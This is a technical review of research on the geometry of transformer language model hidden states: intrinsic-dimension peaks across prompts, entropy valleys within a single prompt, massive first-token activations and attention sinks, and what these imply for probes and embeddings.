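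Informal experiments from 2026 compared trained models with copies that had random weights of the same overall size. In the random copy of GPT-2 Large, most pairs of tokens had a similarity above 0.9 within a few layers. In the trained model, such pairs occurred mainly inside small clusters. The experimenters concluded that the architecture pushes tokens together and that training produces weights that counteract this. They also found that trained ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, collapsed when they ran it far beyond its training depth. This result and the conclusion about the architecture both fit the theorems.

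The second half is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. Training rewards correct predictions, which require distinguishable tokens, so it could spread tokens out without any separate pressure against clustering. The experiments also used only a handful of prompts. Random weights do not always produce complete collapse. Wu and colleagues found that adding normalization to attention in randomly initialised versions of BERT was enough to keep the tokens' distance from their mean well above zero. That measure is less sensitive to crowding than a threshold on similarity. For 128 vectors of length one, it is 11.3 when they are all perpendicular to each other and still 3.6 when every pair has a similarity of 0.9.

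## Dimension across many prompts, layer by layer

The theorems on collapse do not cover complete trained models, so researchers estimate the dimension of those models' hidden states empirically. When they use the last token's hidden state from each of several thousand prompts, the estimated intrinsic dimension usually rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle layers and then falls. Even at the peak, the estimate is usually in the tens or lower, although the hidden states in these models have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. Researchers disagree about what the models are doing at the peak, and about whether the estimates measure dimension at all.

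### The peak in five models

Cheng and colleagues give the most detailed account. They drew five partitions of 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of the text collections Bookcorpus, WikiText-103 and the Pile, and ran them through Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. The sequences could end mid-sentence. Using the GRIDE estimator, they found that the hidden states had an intrinsic dimension of order 10 in a 4,096-dimensional space.

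In four of the models, the peak starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. By convention, the peak ends at the first inflection point after the maximum and starts where the rising curve reaches the same height. All five models also have a second rise near the output, which is smaller than the first except in OLMo. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT. A smaller and a larger Pythia model also had the peak.

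To test whether the peak depends on the content of the text, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection and cut the result into new sequences, which kept the same word frequencies but had no grammar or coherent meaning. The dimension of these sequences stayed low at every layer, whereas shuffling raises the dimension of the cloud of tokens within a single prompt. A plausible reason is that shuffled context gives the model little to add to the last token, so the final states vary mainly with the last word.

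The peak also depends on training. In Pythia, which has public checkpoints from the whole training run, the untrained network has no peak. As training continues, the dimension increases at every layer and the profile becomes more peaked, up to the last checkpoint at step 143,000.

### Which prompts are neighbours

Two layers can have the same dimension but arrange the prompts differently. Cheng and colleagues compared arrangements with a measure called information imbalance, defined below for $N$ prompts and two sets of hidden states, $A$ and $B$.

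1. For each prompt $i$, find its nearest neighbour $n(i)$ in $A$.
2. Rank all the other prompts by their distance from $i$ in $B$, and note the rank $r^B_{i,n(i)}$ of that neighbour.
3. Add up the ranks and rescale:
$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i} r^B_{i,n(i)}.$$

If nearest neighbours in $A$ are no closer than random prompts in $B$, their average rank in $B$ is about $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is about 1. If they are also nearest neighbours in $B$, every rank is 1 and $\Delta$ is $2/N$, which is almost zero. With 10,000 prompts, a $\Delta$ of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour in $A$ is on average the 500th nearest in $B$.

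The measure is asymmetric. Let $A$ be the positions of cities on a map and $B$ their longitudes alone. Cities that are close on the map have similar longitudes, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is small. But cities with similar longitudes can be far apart, as Stockholm and Cape Town are, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is large. A low value in only one direction suggests that one set of states contains the information in the other and more.

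The imbalance from each layer to the first layer is highest around the dimension peak, so prompts that are close together at the peak are often far apart at the input. In the earliest layers, the last token's hidden state contains little information about its context, so its neighbours are probably prompts with the same or a similar last word. By the peak, the earlier words have changed which prompts are close together.

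Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the following layers each layer could predict with an imbalance of at most 0.1. The count dips at the peak, so the arrangement changes again soon afterwards. The peak layers of different models, however, predict each other well. Those of Pythia and OPT, which have the highest dimensions, predict the peak layers of the other models better than they are predicted by them. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also match closely, so two models can agree without a high dimension.

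These results depend partly on the measure. Cheng and colleagues tried three other ways of comparing layers. Only linear CKA gave interpretable results, which broadly agreed with those from information imbalance.

### What classifiers can read at the peak

To find out what information the hidden states contain, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and task. Each probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from its hidden state at that layer.

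Two tasks tested surface features of the text. Probes for the number of tokens in a sentence became much less accurate from the start of the peak or shortly before. Probes for whether a particular word had occurred also lost accuracy over the early layers, but recovered after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a word. Three other tasks required grammar or meaning: detecting ungrammatical word order, detecting a word that makes a sentence incoherent, and judging whether two events come in a plausible order. Accuracy on these tasks generally reached or approached its maximum within the peak and then stayed roughly constant. The accuracy of linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments showed the same pattern.

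OPT is the best evidence that the timing is more than a coincidence, because its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models and the changes in probe accuracy come later too. But it is only one model, and nobody in this experiment altered the dimension to see whether accuracy would change too. Accuracy stays high after the dimension falls, so a model does not need a high dimension to keep this information available.

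The peak may also be related to how well a model predicts text. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, earlier peaks tended to occur with lower average surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, $p = 0.01$). Higher peaks also tended to occur with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker and not statistically significant ($-0.46$, $p = 0.09$). Each model contributes three of the 15 points, so the points are not independent, and a single model with a late peak, such as OPT, can strongly influence the result.

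### Meaning at the peak or after it

In an earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues worked mainly with transformers for protein sequences and images and looked only briefly at language models. They found that dimension peaked in the early layers, then fell into a valley, and in some models rose to a second peak. The semantic properties of the data, such as the class of an image, were clearest in the valley.

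Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. They used the last token's vector, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence. Valeriani and colleagues also tested for meaning by checking whether nearest neighbours shared a property, and this test can miss a property that a trained probe detects.

Suppose 10,000 hidden states are split evenly between two classes. One coordinate is 0 for the first class and 0.5 for the second, and 20 other coordinates vary independently of the class with a standard deviation of 1. A probe can read the class from the first coordinate without error. But the squared distance from a typical state to its nearest neighbour is about 11, and a difference in class adds only 0.25 to the squared distance between two states, so the nearest neighbour has the same class only about 55 per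 cent of the time. If a later layer removes 18 of the 20 irrelevant coordinates, the dimension drops from about 20 to 2 and the probe remains as accurate as before. The typical squared distance to the nearest neighbour, however, falls to about 0.001, so nearly every state has a nearest neighbour of its own class.

A model could therefore extract meaning at the peak and discard other variation in the valley. Both studies' results fit this account, but neither study tested it directly.

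Comparisons with brain activity also give conflicting results. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used language models' hidden states for image captions to predict brain activity, and layers after the high-dimensional phase did this best. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, cite an earlier brain-imaging study by Antonello and Cheng in which the states at the peak in dimension were the most brain-like. How well a layer predicts brain activity depends on what the person was seeing or hearing, so this evidence cannot establish where a model first processes meaning.

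### How general the peak is

The peak is easy to reproduce on ordinary text. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used Wikipedia sequences of 100 words instead of 20 tokens, and TwoNN instead of GRIDE. Every model tested had a peak in its middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second one near the output.

The height of the peak seems to depend little on the width of the model. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their hidden states have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, but the TwoNN estimate peaks at about 19 to 22 in all of them. Mabrok also expresses these peaks as 1 to 3 per cent of the available dimensions, a percentage that varies mainly because the width does. A peak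 of 20 is 2.6 per cent of 768 dimensions and 1.0 per cent of 2,048.

The evidence is more mixed when the prompts are tasks. Joshi and colleagues estimated the dimension in 28 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and found values between about 5 and 37. The clearest hump was in the MLP outputs, before each layer adds them to the residual stream. The dimension of the hidden states changed more smoothly, closer to a steady trend. Cheng and colleagues describe a peak in the hidden states, so the results from the 28 models support it less strongly than the word "hump" suggests.

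Joshi and colleagues also applied the unembedding step to the hidden state at every layer, to see how early a model could give the right answer. On questions about cause and effect, accuracy rose as the dimension fell after a sharp peak. On science and mathematics questions, the profile was flatter, but the largest gain in accuracy still came after the peak. In larger Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point. They call the evidence correlational. A low dimension at the last layer predicted accuracy weakly at best, and the correlation disappeared among models that did better than the baseline.

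Some models and tasks show no peak. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, tested four models on eight datasets. Classifying news articles by topic always produced a peak, but judging whether two questions are duplicates did not consistently produce one. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a clear peak in Llama-3-8B on exam questions but none in Llama-2-7B. The peak is therefore common in last-token states on varied text, but less reliable on narrow tasks where all prompts follow the same template.

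### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before a question. The model's weights stay the same, but the last token can draw on the examples. Doimo and colleagues measured the effect on dimension using 9,181 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In Llama-3-8B, the dimension starts at about 2.5 and peaks around layer 16, at 14 without examples and 16.5 with five. It drops sharply over the next three layers, then continues to decline gradually with examples but rises again without them.

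Janapati and Ji tried prompts with up to 20 examples and averaged the dimension over all layers. The average fluctuated or rose up to about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. Some prompts shared examples, which could have made their hidden states artificially similar, so they repeated the test without shared examples and again found a rise followed by a plateau. Joshi and colleagues instead reported that the dimension falls as the number of examples grows, but they measured it in the MLP output of the last layer.

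| Study | Vectors measured | Estimator | Effect of more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo and colleagues | Last-token states after normalization, each layer | GRIDE | Higher peak, then a steady decline |
| Janapati and Ji | Last-token states, averaged over layers | TwoNN | Higher average up to 5–10 examples, then level or lower |
| Joshi and colleagues | MLP output for the last token, last layer | MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE | Lower dimension |

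The results are mostly compatible, since examples can raise the dimension in the middle layers and lower it near the output. Doimo and colleagues saw signs of both in a single model. Near the output, where the model must produce one of four letters, hidden states for the same letter gather around the same unembedding vector. The estimators use near neighbours, which mostly lie within one group, so the hidden states must also vary along fewer directions inside each group for the estimate to fall.

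Janapati and Ji report that prompts with five or more examples have a higher dimension than prompts without examples at all layers, including the last ones. Doimo and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3-8B, and the same benchmark, but found that the dimension for prompts without examples rises again in the late layers, while it declines for the other prompts. Doimo and colleagues used GRIDE to compare the 32nd neighbour with the 16th, which makes their estimates less sensitive to small-scale noise than TwoNN estimates. They also measured the states after normalization, and the two groups chose their examples differently. Any of these differences could affect the late-layer results. The two papers also disagree on fine-tuned models. Doimo and colleagues found that the dimension peaks at 21, while Janapati and Ji found values close to those of the original model.

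The rise in dimension in the middle layers does not mean that the prompts become less organized. Doimo and colleagues grouped the hidden states into clusters and compared these with the 57 exam subjects, using an index that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In Llama-3-8B the best match rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five. It occurred around layers 3 and 4, long before the dimension peak, and 75 of the 77 clusters there each consisted mostly of prompts from a single subject. Repeated text may explain part of this, because the examples came from a set with only five per subject, so five-example prompts on the same subject probably shared all five.

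Accuracy results suggest that the changes in dimension may matter for the task. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset that Janapati and Ji tested, the number of examples with the highest average dimension also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. But accuracy usually levelled off too, so many different numbers of examples gave nearly the best accuracy. Fine-tuned models were more accurate than models with examples in the prompt, even though their dimension was lower.

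### Too few neighbours in high dimensions

All of these estimates rely on distances between neighbours, and in high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. If 10,000 points are scattered evenly in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is typically about $10{,}000^{-1/d}$ away from it. That distance is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.63 in 20 and 0.91 in 100. Halving it in 20 dimensions would require about a million times as many points.

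TwoNN and related estimators assume a constant density over a region that, in 20 dimensions, covers a large part of the point cloud, so the assumption is unlikely to hold. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on data of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased.

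Some checks in the studies above do not address this problem. Cheng and colleagues obtained consistent estimates from five partitions, but all five contained 10,000 sequences, so they would share any error that depends on sample size. Janapati and Ji found a correlation of 0.7 between TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator. Both methods use neighbour distances and rely on the same assumption, so their estimates can agree and both be wrong. Comparing GRIDE at several scales is a better check on noise and curvature, but it still depends on constant density.

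Researchers often treat the estimates as lower bounds and compare only how they rise and fall across layers. This works if the error is similar at every layer, which Schulte and Rügamer dispute.

### Whether a layer can raise the dimension

Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which describes how quickly the probability $\mu$ inside a small ball around a point $x$ shrinks with the radius $r$:

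$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Network layers are Lipschitz maps, so they cannot increase any distance by more than some fixed factor $L$. Everything within a distance $r$ of $x$ therefore ends up within $Lr$ of the output for $x$. The ball of radius $Lr$ around the output contains at least as much probability as the original ball, so its probability cannot shrink faster as $r$ goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the true dimension never increases from layer to layer. Yet the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of image networks and of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

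The conclusion follows for networks that turn one image vector into the next. It does not follow for last-token states, whose dimension can in principle rise because attention also brings in information from other tokens. For example, if the first token of a two-token prompt has the vector $(0, a)$ and the last has $(b, 0)$, with $a$ and $b$ varying independently across prompts, the last-token vectors lie on a line. If the last token attends equally to both and the layer adds the average to its input, the new last-token vector is $(1.5b,\ 0.5a)$, so these vectors now fill a plane. The theorem still holds for the pair of tokens together, which had two dimensions from the start.

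Schulte and Rügamer's second argument does apply to last tokens. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts of a given length, and each produces one last-token hidden state per layer. A finite set of points has a pointwise dimension of zero, because a small enough ball around any point contains only that point. By this definition, the true dimension is zero at every layer, and any estimate above zero is wrong.

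The definition is too strict to be useful for text, however, because it describes distances far smaller than those between actual prompts. The estimates describe the shape of the cloud at the distances between neighbouring points, and that shape can change even if the limiting dimension does not. For example, an estimator given a few hundred points from a strip one unit long and a thousandth of a unit wide returns a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the width to one unit, the estimate rises to about 2, although the strip was already two-dimensional. A rising estimate can therefore mean that a layer has amplified differences that were previously too small to detect.

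### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in the distances themselves, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, a point's near and more distant neighbours move away from it by similar amounts. If the first and second neighbours are 10 and 11 units away, and this ratio of 1.1 is the median, the TwoNN formula gives a dimension of 7.3. If both distances grow by 10 units, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate rises to 14.2. In later layers, the more distant neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimate falls again.

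The width of the models cannot explain the observed change, since it is 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine similarity between prompts also changes little with depth, staying near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. The hidden states become longer, in a pattern similar to that of the neighbour distances, but a uniform increase in length leaves the ratios of distances unchanged. Variation along additional directions could produce the change, because it adds a similar amount to most squared distances.

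The entropy measurements fit this explanation. Schulte and Rügamer computed the representation entropy of the same clouds and found that it rises and falls with the estimated dimension. They propose treating the dimension estimates as a sign of how evenly variance is spread over straight directions, and reporting entropy alongside them. Entropy and dimension are not interchangeable, but their similar curves make the mid-depth peak harder to dismiss as an error of nearest-neighbour methods, because entropy is computed from the whole cloud and needs no assumption about local density. Unlike this entropy across prompts, the entropy within a single prompt falls in the middle layers of many models.

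## Entropy within one prompt, layer by layer

The profile reverses when researchers measure all the tokens of one prompt instead of the last tokens of many prompts. In most transformers trained to predict the next token, the representation entropy of a prompt falls in the middle layers and rises again near the output. This drop is called the compression valley. Experiments link it to one very long vector, usually the first token's, so low entropy does not necessarily mean that the other tokens' vectors have become more alike.

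### The valley in next-token predictors

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy on Wikipedia text in three kinds of model. Pythia-410M predicts the next token, and each of its tokens can attend only to itself and earlier ones. BERT fills in missing words, and its tokens can attend to the whole text. Mamba-370M, a state-space model, also predicts the next token, but instead of using attention it carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next. In Pythia the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. In BERT it stays high and changes much less, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. Among Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop is larger in bigger models.

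Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to next-token training and found support for this in image models. AIM, a transformer that predicts an image patch by patch, also has an entropy valley, and its middle layers give the best classification accuracy. In four image transformers with other training objectives, accuracy kept rising until the last layer. But Mamba also learns by predicting the next token and has no deep valley, so next-token training alone is not enough to produce one. Differences between Pythia's and BERT's attention masks or training texts could also contribute.

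Skean and colleagues found that the entropy falls markedly after each layer adds the outputs of attention and the MLP to the residual stream. They found only mild compression in those outputs and in the input to attention. They suggest that the addition filters out noise. A long first-token vector would be a simpler explanation, because it persists in the residual stream from layer to layer. Normalization shrinks it to roughly the length of the other vectors before attention.

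The same study compared layers as sources of embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts for tasks such as search and classification. On 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 16 per cent on average, depending on the model. An earlier paper by the same group, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, gives average scores for three models:

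| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba-130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| LLM2Vec 8B, adapted for embeddings | 64.7% | 66.8% |

These differences somewhat overstate what a user would gain by fixing a layer in advance, because the best layer was picked from many after the scores were known. They also don't show that the gain is linked to the entropy valley, since Mamba's entropy hardly dips, yet it gains slightly more than Pythia.

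### Differences between prompts

An average curve can hide large differences between prompts. In the 2024 paper, Skean and colleagues plotted the distribution of prompt entropy at each layer. For prompts from a medical chatbot dataset, the distribution had two peaks in the middle layers of the transformers but only one in Mamba.

The cause of the two humps remains unknown after tests of three explanations. Prompt length did not correlate with the humps. Reading prompts from both groups revealed no difference in difficulty or medical vocabulary. Some articles in the medical prompts also appear in the Pile, a text collection used to train Pythia and Mamba, but they were spread evenly over both humps.

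The number of very long vectors is another possible explanation. Massive activations can also occur on punctuation and other delimiters, so some prompts may have more than one very long vector. Two equally long vectors at right angles would give an entropy of about 0.69 nats, compared with nearly zero for a single one, but two pointing in the same direction would not raise the entropy. Skean and colleagues did not report how many such vectors each prompt contained.

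Changing the prompts had clearer effects. Skean and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and replaced a growing share of the tokens with copies of one token from the same prompt. The entropy in Pythia's middle layers fell, which they interpret as the model detecting the repetition and discarding the redundancy. But part of the drop follows from the definition of entropy. If 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the entropy is 4.61 nats. If 50 of them share one vector, the entropy is already down to 2.65 nats at the input to the first layer. Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary raised the entropy, mainly in the first few layers.

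The evidence that a deeper entropy valley helps a model answer questions is weak. Across the subjects of the MMLU benchmark, lower entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama-3-8B was associated with higher accuracy (correlation $-0.43$). Skean and colleagues contrast this with Mamba2-8B, which showed no such relationship. But Mamba2-8B answered only 26.8 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so its accuracy had almost no real variation for entropy to predict.

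### Removing the long vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a prompt's entropy must be low if one token's vector is much longer than all the others. They then tested whether this happens in practice on 7,500 school maths problems with six models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. In most of these models, the first token's vector grows abruptly at a fixed layer, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In Pythia-410M this is layer 5, whatever the prompt. Gemma 7B is an exception, because its first token's vector is long from the start and the other tokens' vectors shrink instead. Entropy drops where the gap in length opens up. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in entropy had an average correlation of $-0.9$.

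Attention sinks appear at about the same depth. The researchers counted a head as a sink if its attention weight on the first token, averaged over the prompt's tokens, was at least 0.3. The correlation between changes in the vector's length and changes in the share of sink heads was weaker, at 0.58.

To test cause and effect, they prevented the long vector from forming. In Llama-3-8B, the first layer's MLP produces this vector, so they deleted that MLP's output for the first token only, kept the attention output, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table compares the middle layers with and without this change.

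| Llama-3-8B | Unchanged | MLP output removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first token's vector | Over 100 times that of the others | Within twice that of the others |
| Entropy, as reported | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads that are sinks | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |

In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the vector grows in more than one stage. Removing one stage restored part of the entropy, and removing all of them eliminated the valley. In another test on Pythia-410M, the researchers capped the largest entries of the long vector, and the entropy rose as the vector got shorter. In some models the sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered, so the long vector cannot be the only cause of sinks in every model.

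The unit of these entropy values is unclear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give them in bits in the text but label their plots "normalized entropy" without defining the normalization. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to $2^{0.5} = 1.4$ directions. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum, which is $\ln 200$ for a prompt of 200 tokens, it corresponds to $200^{0.5} = 14$ directions. The second reading is more plausible, because an entropy of 0.5 bits requires at least 89 per cent of the total squared length to lie along one direction. Once the first token no longer dominates, this is possible only if almost all the other tokens lie close to the same line. On both readings, 0.02 means little more than one direction.

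The ablation shows that the long vector causes the low measured entropy, but not whether the other tokens also become more alike in the middle layers. Testing that would require keeping the long vector in the model and excluding the first token from the entropy calculation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this measurement. The ablated model cannot settle the question, because removing the sinks changes what the other tokens attend to. They may then exchange more information and become more similar than they are in the intact model.

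### The three-phase account

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a wider theory on these results, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine. It divides the layers into three phases:

- **Mixing** takes up at most the first 20 per cent of the layers. Attention spreads over many tokens, so each token collects information from its context.
- **Compression** lasts until about 85 per cent of the depth. It begins when the long vector appears. Many heads now attend mostly to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the other tokens.
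- **Refinement** takes up the remaining layers. The other tokens' vectors grow until the first is less than ten times as long, and the entropy rises. Heads now attend mostly to specific positions, such as the current or the previous token.

The attention patterns support much of this description. The researchers computed the entropy of each token's attention weights, which is high when a token attends broadly. The average fell from above 0.7 in the early layers to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the long vector appeared. It rose again near the output in Bloom-1.7B, the only one of these models without rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. The researchers think Bloom cannot form sharp positional patterns without them. The phases also vary in length. In Llama-3-8B, the long vector forms in the first layer, so there is almost no mixing phase.

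The theory also predicts that the phases suit different tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this by applying the unembedding step to every layer and measuring perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, on Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output, often most sharply in the refinement phase. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed until 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, then rose. But linear classifiers trained on the hidden states did best at 25 to 75 per cent of the depth, as did embeddings on 32 MTEB tasks. The researchers conclude that compression helps with embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant detail, while predicting the next token requires the later expansion.

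The ablations test only the start of the compression phase. They show that the long vector lowers the entropy and, in most of the models tested, produces the sinks. The researchers did not report how the ablations affected embeddings, so the case that compression improves them rests on compression and the best embeddings occurring at similar depths. If the embeddings were equally good without the long vector, the entropy valley would not explain why the middle layers are useful. The ablations also do not test the purpose of the refinement phase, because they remove the long vector at its origin but not the later growth of the other vectors.

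### Whether low-entropy layers give the best embeddings

Newer models do not show the same match between low entropy and good embeddings. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Its main test uses three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For "the dog chased the cat", a paraphrase could be "the cat fled from the dog" and a distractor "the cat chased the dog". A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random, it would succeed a third of the time.

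When Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, performance often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. Last-token embeddings improved slowly or stayed level over the same depth. Performance on MTEB classification, retrieval and similarity tasks also dipped, at 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, where prompt entropy reached its minimum and began to rise. The best scores were usually in the last few layers, though not always the very last. Clustering and reranking showed no dip.

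Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to identify each token from its own hidden state, and these also did worst around mid-depth. Wording and meaning were therefore both hard to extract with simple methods in the same layers, so the middle layers were not simply replacing information about wording with information about meaning.

In all three studies, the last layer is often not the best one for embeddings. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the results are described only roughly, since a curve can peak at 30 or 70 per cent of the depth and still dip at 50. But best scores in the last few layers conflict with a decline after 75 per cent. This may be because Rizwan and colleagues tested different models from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues.

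The long first-token vector could also distort the embeddings themselves. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, the first has a vector of length 1,000 that is the same in every prompt, and all the others have length 1. The average over all tokens then includes a constant part of length 5, while the other tokens contribute a part of length at most 1. Rizwan and colleagues scale this average to length one, so in this example the distance between two prompts would depend mainly on the sum of their other token vectors, not on the average of those vectors. A paraphrase longer than the original can then be far from it, while a distractor as long as the original stays close.

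This would explain why performance dips more for averaged embeddings than for last-token ones, which do not include the first token's vector. It does not explain the poor identification of individual tokens. It also does not easily fit one of the embedding models, in which every token can attend to all the others. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar mid-depth dip in that model even though its entropy stayed roughly constant, so performance can dip without low prompt entropy.

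### Measurements after centring

The entropies in the studies above are uncentred. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, subtracted the mean and computed effective rank from the variance shares of what remained. He ran 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, giving 19,880 prompt-model pairs. Effective rank again fell to a minimum inside the network and rose towards the output.

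Eliasof repeated the calculation with other treatments of the same vectors. The second column gives the share of combinations in which effective rank is lowest somewhere between the first and last sampled layers, and the third gives the average rise in effective rank from that minimum to the last layer.

| Treatment of token vectors | Minimum inside the network | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 99.97% | 23.2 |
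| Centred, then each scaled to length one | 91.3% | 15.9 |
| Uncentred | 85.7% | 7.6 |

The valley therefore remains when the vectors are centred. Scaling every vector to length one removes the influence of a very long token only if it is done before centring. If all the vectors in the earlier 200-token prompt are perpendicular, the mean has a component of length 5 along the first token's direction, and subtracting it gives every other token a component of $-5$ along that direction. These other tokens then have a cosine similarity of about $25/26 = 0.96$ with one another, which scaling does not change, and the effective rank is about 1.4. Scaling first and centring afterwards would give an effective rank of 199.

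Several other results are consistent with a long first-token vector causing the valley. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum was at about 11 per cent of the depth, or around layer 3 of 28, counting from zero. In the closely related Qwen2-7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to ablate layers 3 and 4 to stop the long vector from forming. The minimum hardly depended on the content of the prompt. It stayed at the same layer when the model was asked to inspect the answer options instead of choosing one, and replacing the options with placeholders barely changed the compressed region. At the minimum, attention raised the effective rank by about 5 per cent, though it should have lowered the rank if averaging by attention caused the valley. The MLP lowered the rank by about 7 per cent.

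The later layers responded more to content. Eliasof measured how strongly the tokens of different answer options varied together, and found that this changed when he replaced the options. He therefore describes the models as first compressing the prompt and then comparing the options. But the same fall and rise appeared when three of the models wrote free-form answers with no options listed, so the compression is not specific to comparison.

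### Why one cloud has a peak and the other a valley

The peak across prompts and the valley within a prompt can occur in the same layer of the same model. Cheng and colleagues use only the last token of each prompt, so their data exclude the first token's long vector. Measurements within a prompt include that vector, which can account for almost all of the variance.

The choice of points matters more than the statistical method. Cheng and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension, a local quantity, while studies of single prompts mostly use entropy, which depends on the whole cloud of points. But Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy across prompts follows the estimated dimension, so entropy can show a peak when measured across prompts and a valley when measured within one.

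| Points in the cloud | Measure | Effect of a very long first token | Usual result in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of many prompts | Intrinsic dimension | None | Peak |
| Last tokens of many prompts | Entropy | None | Follows intrinsic dimension |
| All tokens of one prompt | Entropy or effective rank | Can dominate | Valley |

The choice of measure matters within a prompt, because the same layer could have low entropy and high intrinsic dimension. If one of 200 tokens moves extremely far from the rest, the entropy can fall close to zero, but only that token's TwoNN ratio changes, provided it wasn't one of the two nearest neighbours of any other token before it moved.

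Averaging over tokens brings the first token back into the comparison across prompts. This applies to the "dataset entropy" of Skean and colleagues, which uses the mean vector of each prompt. In the 200-token example, every mean contains the constant part of length 5. Without centring, this part adds one dominant direction and lowers the entropy. Centring across prompts removes the constant part if the prompts have the same length.

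Skean and colleagues also informally state a theorem that relates entropy within prompts to entropy across them. For $N$ prompts in $D$ dimensions, dataset entropy grows on the order of $\log(D^2/N)$ if every prompt has nearly maximal entropy, but only $\log(D^2/N^3)$ if every prompt has nearly minimal entropy. With $D = 4{,}096$, the second expression is negative for more than 256 prompts, and entropy cannot be negative. It therefore gives no useful prediction for the thousands of prompts in a typical study, even though the theorem seems to imply that a valley within prompts should produce a valley across them.

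### Shuffled text

The two clouds can differ even without a very long vector. Write the hidden state of token $t$ in prompt $p$ as

$$h_{p,t} = c_p + w_{p,t},$$

where $c_p$ is a part that all tokens of the prompt share, such as information about its topic, and $w_{p,t}$ is a part specific to the token. Within one prompt, $c_p$ is constant and adds no variation. Across prompts, both parts vary. A layer that adds more information about the topic can therefore widen the cloud across prompts without widening any of the clouds within them.

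This helps explain why shuffling lowers the intrinsic dimension across prompts, as Cheng and colleagues found, but raises it within a prompt, as Viswanathan and colleagues found in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025).

Suppose that in normal text $c_p$ varies in 10 independent directions and $w_{p,t}$ in 5 others. The dimension is 15 across prompts and 5 within each. Shuffling destroys the topic and the grammar, so $c_p$ no longer varies much. It also breaks up phrases in which neighbouring words constrain each other, so the token-specific parts may vary more freely, say in 8 directions. The dimension is now 8 in both clouds, down from 15 across prompts and up from 5 within each.

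Real hidden states may not split this neatly, because context can change each token differently. The increase within a prompt is consistent with the entropy measurements on Pythia-410M, where random tokens also spread the hidden states out. But those prompts contained different words from the originals, while shuffling changes only the order.

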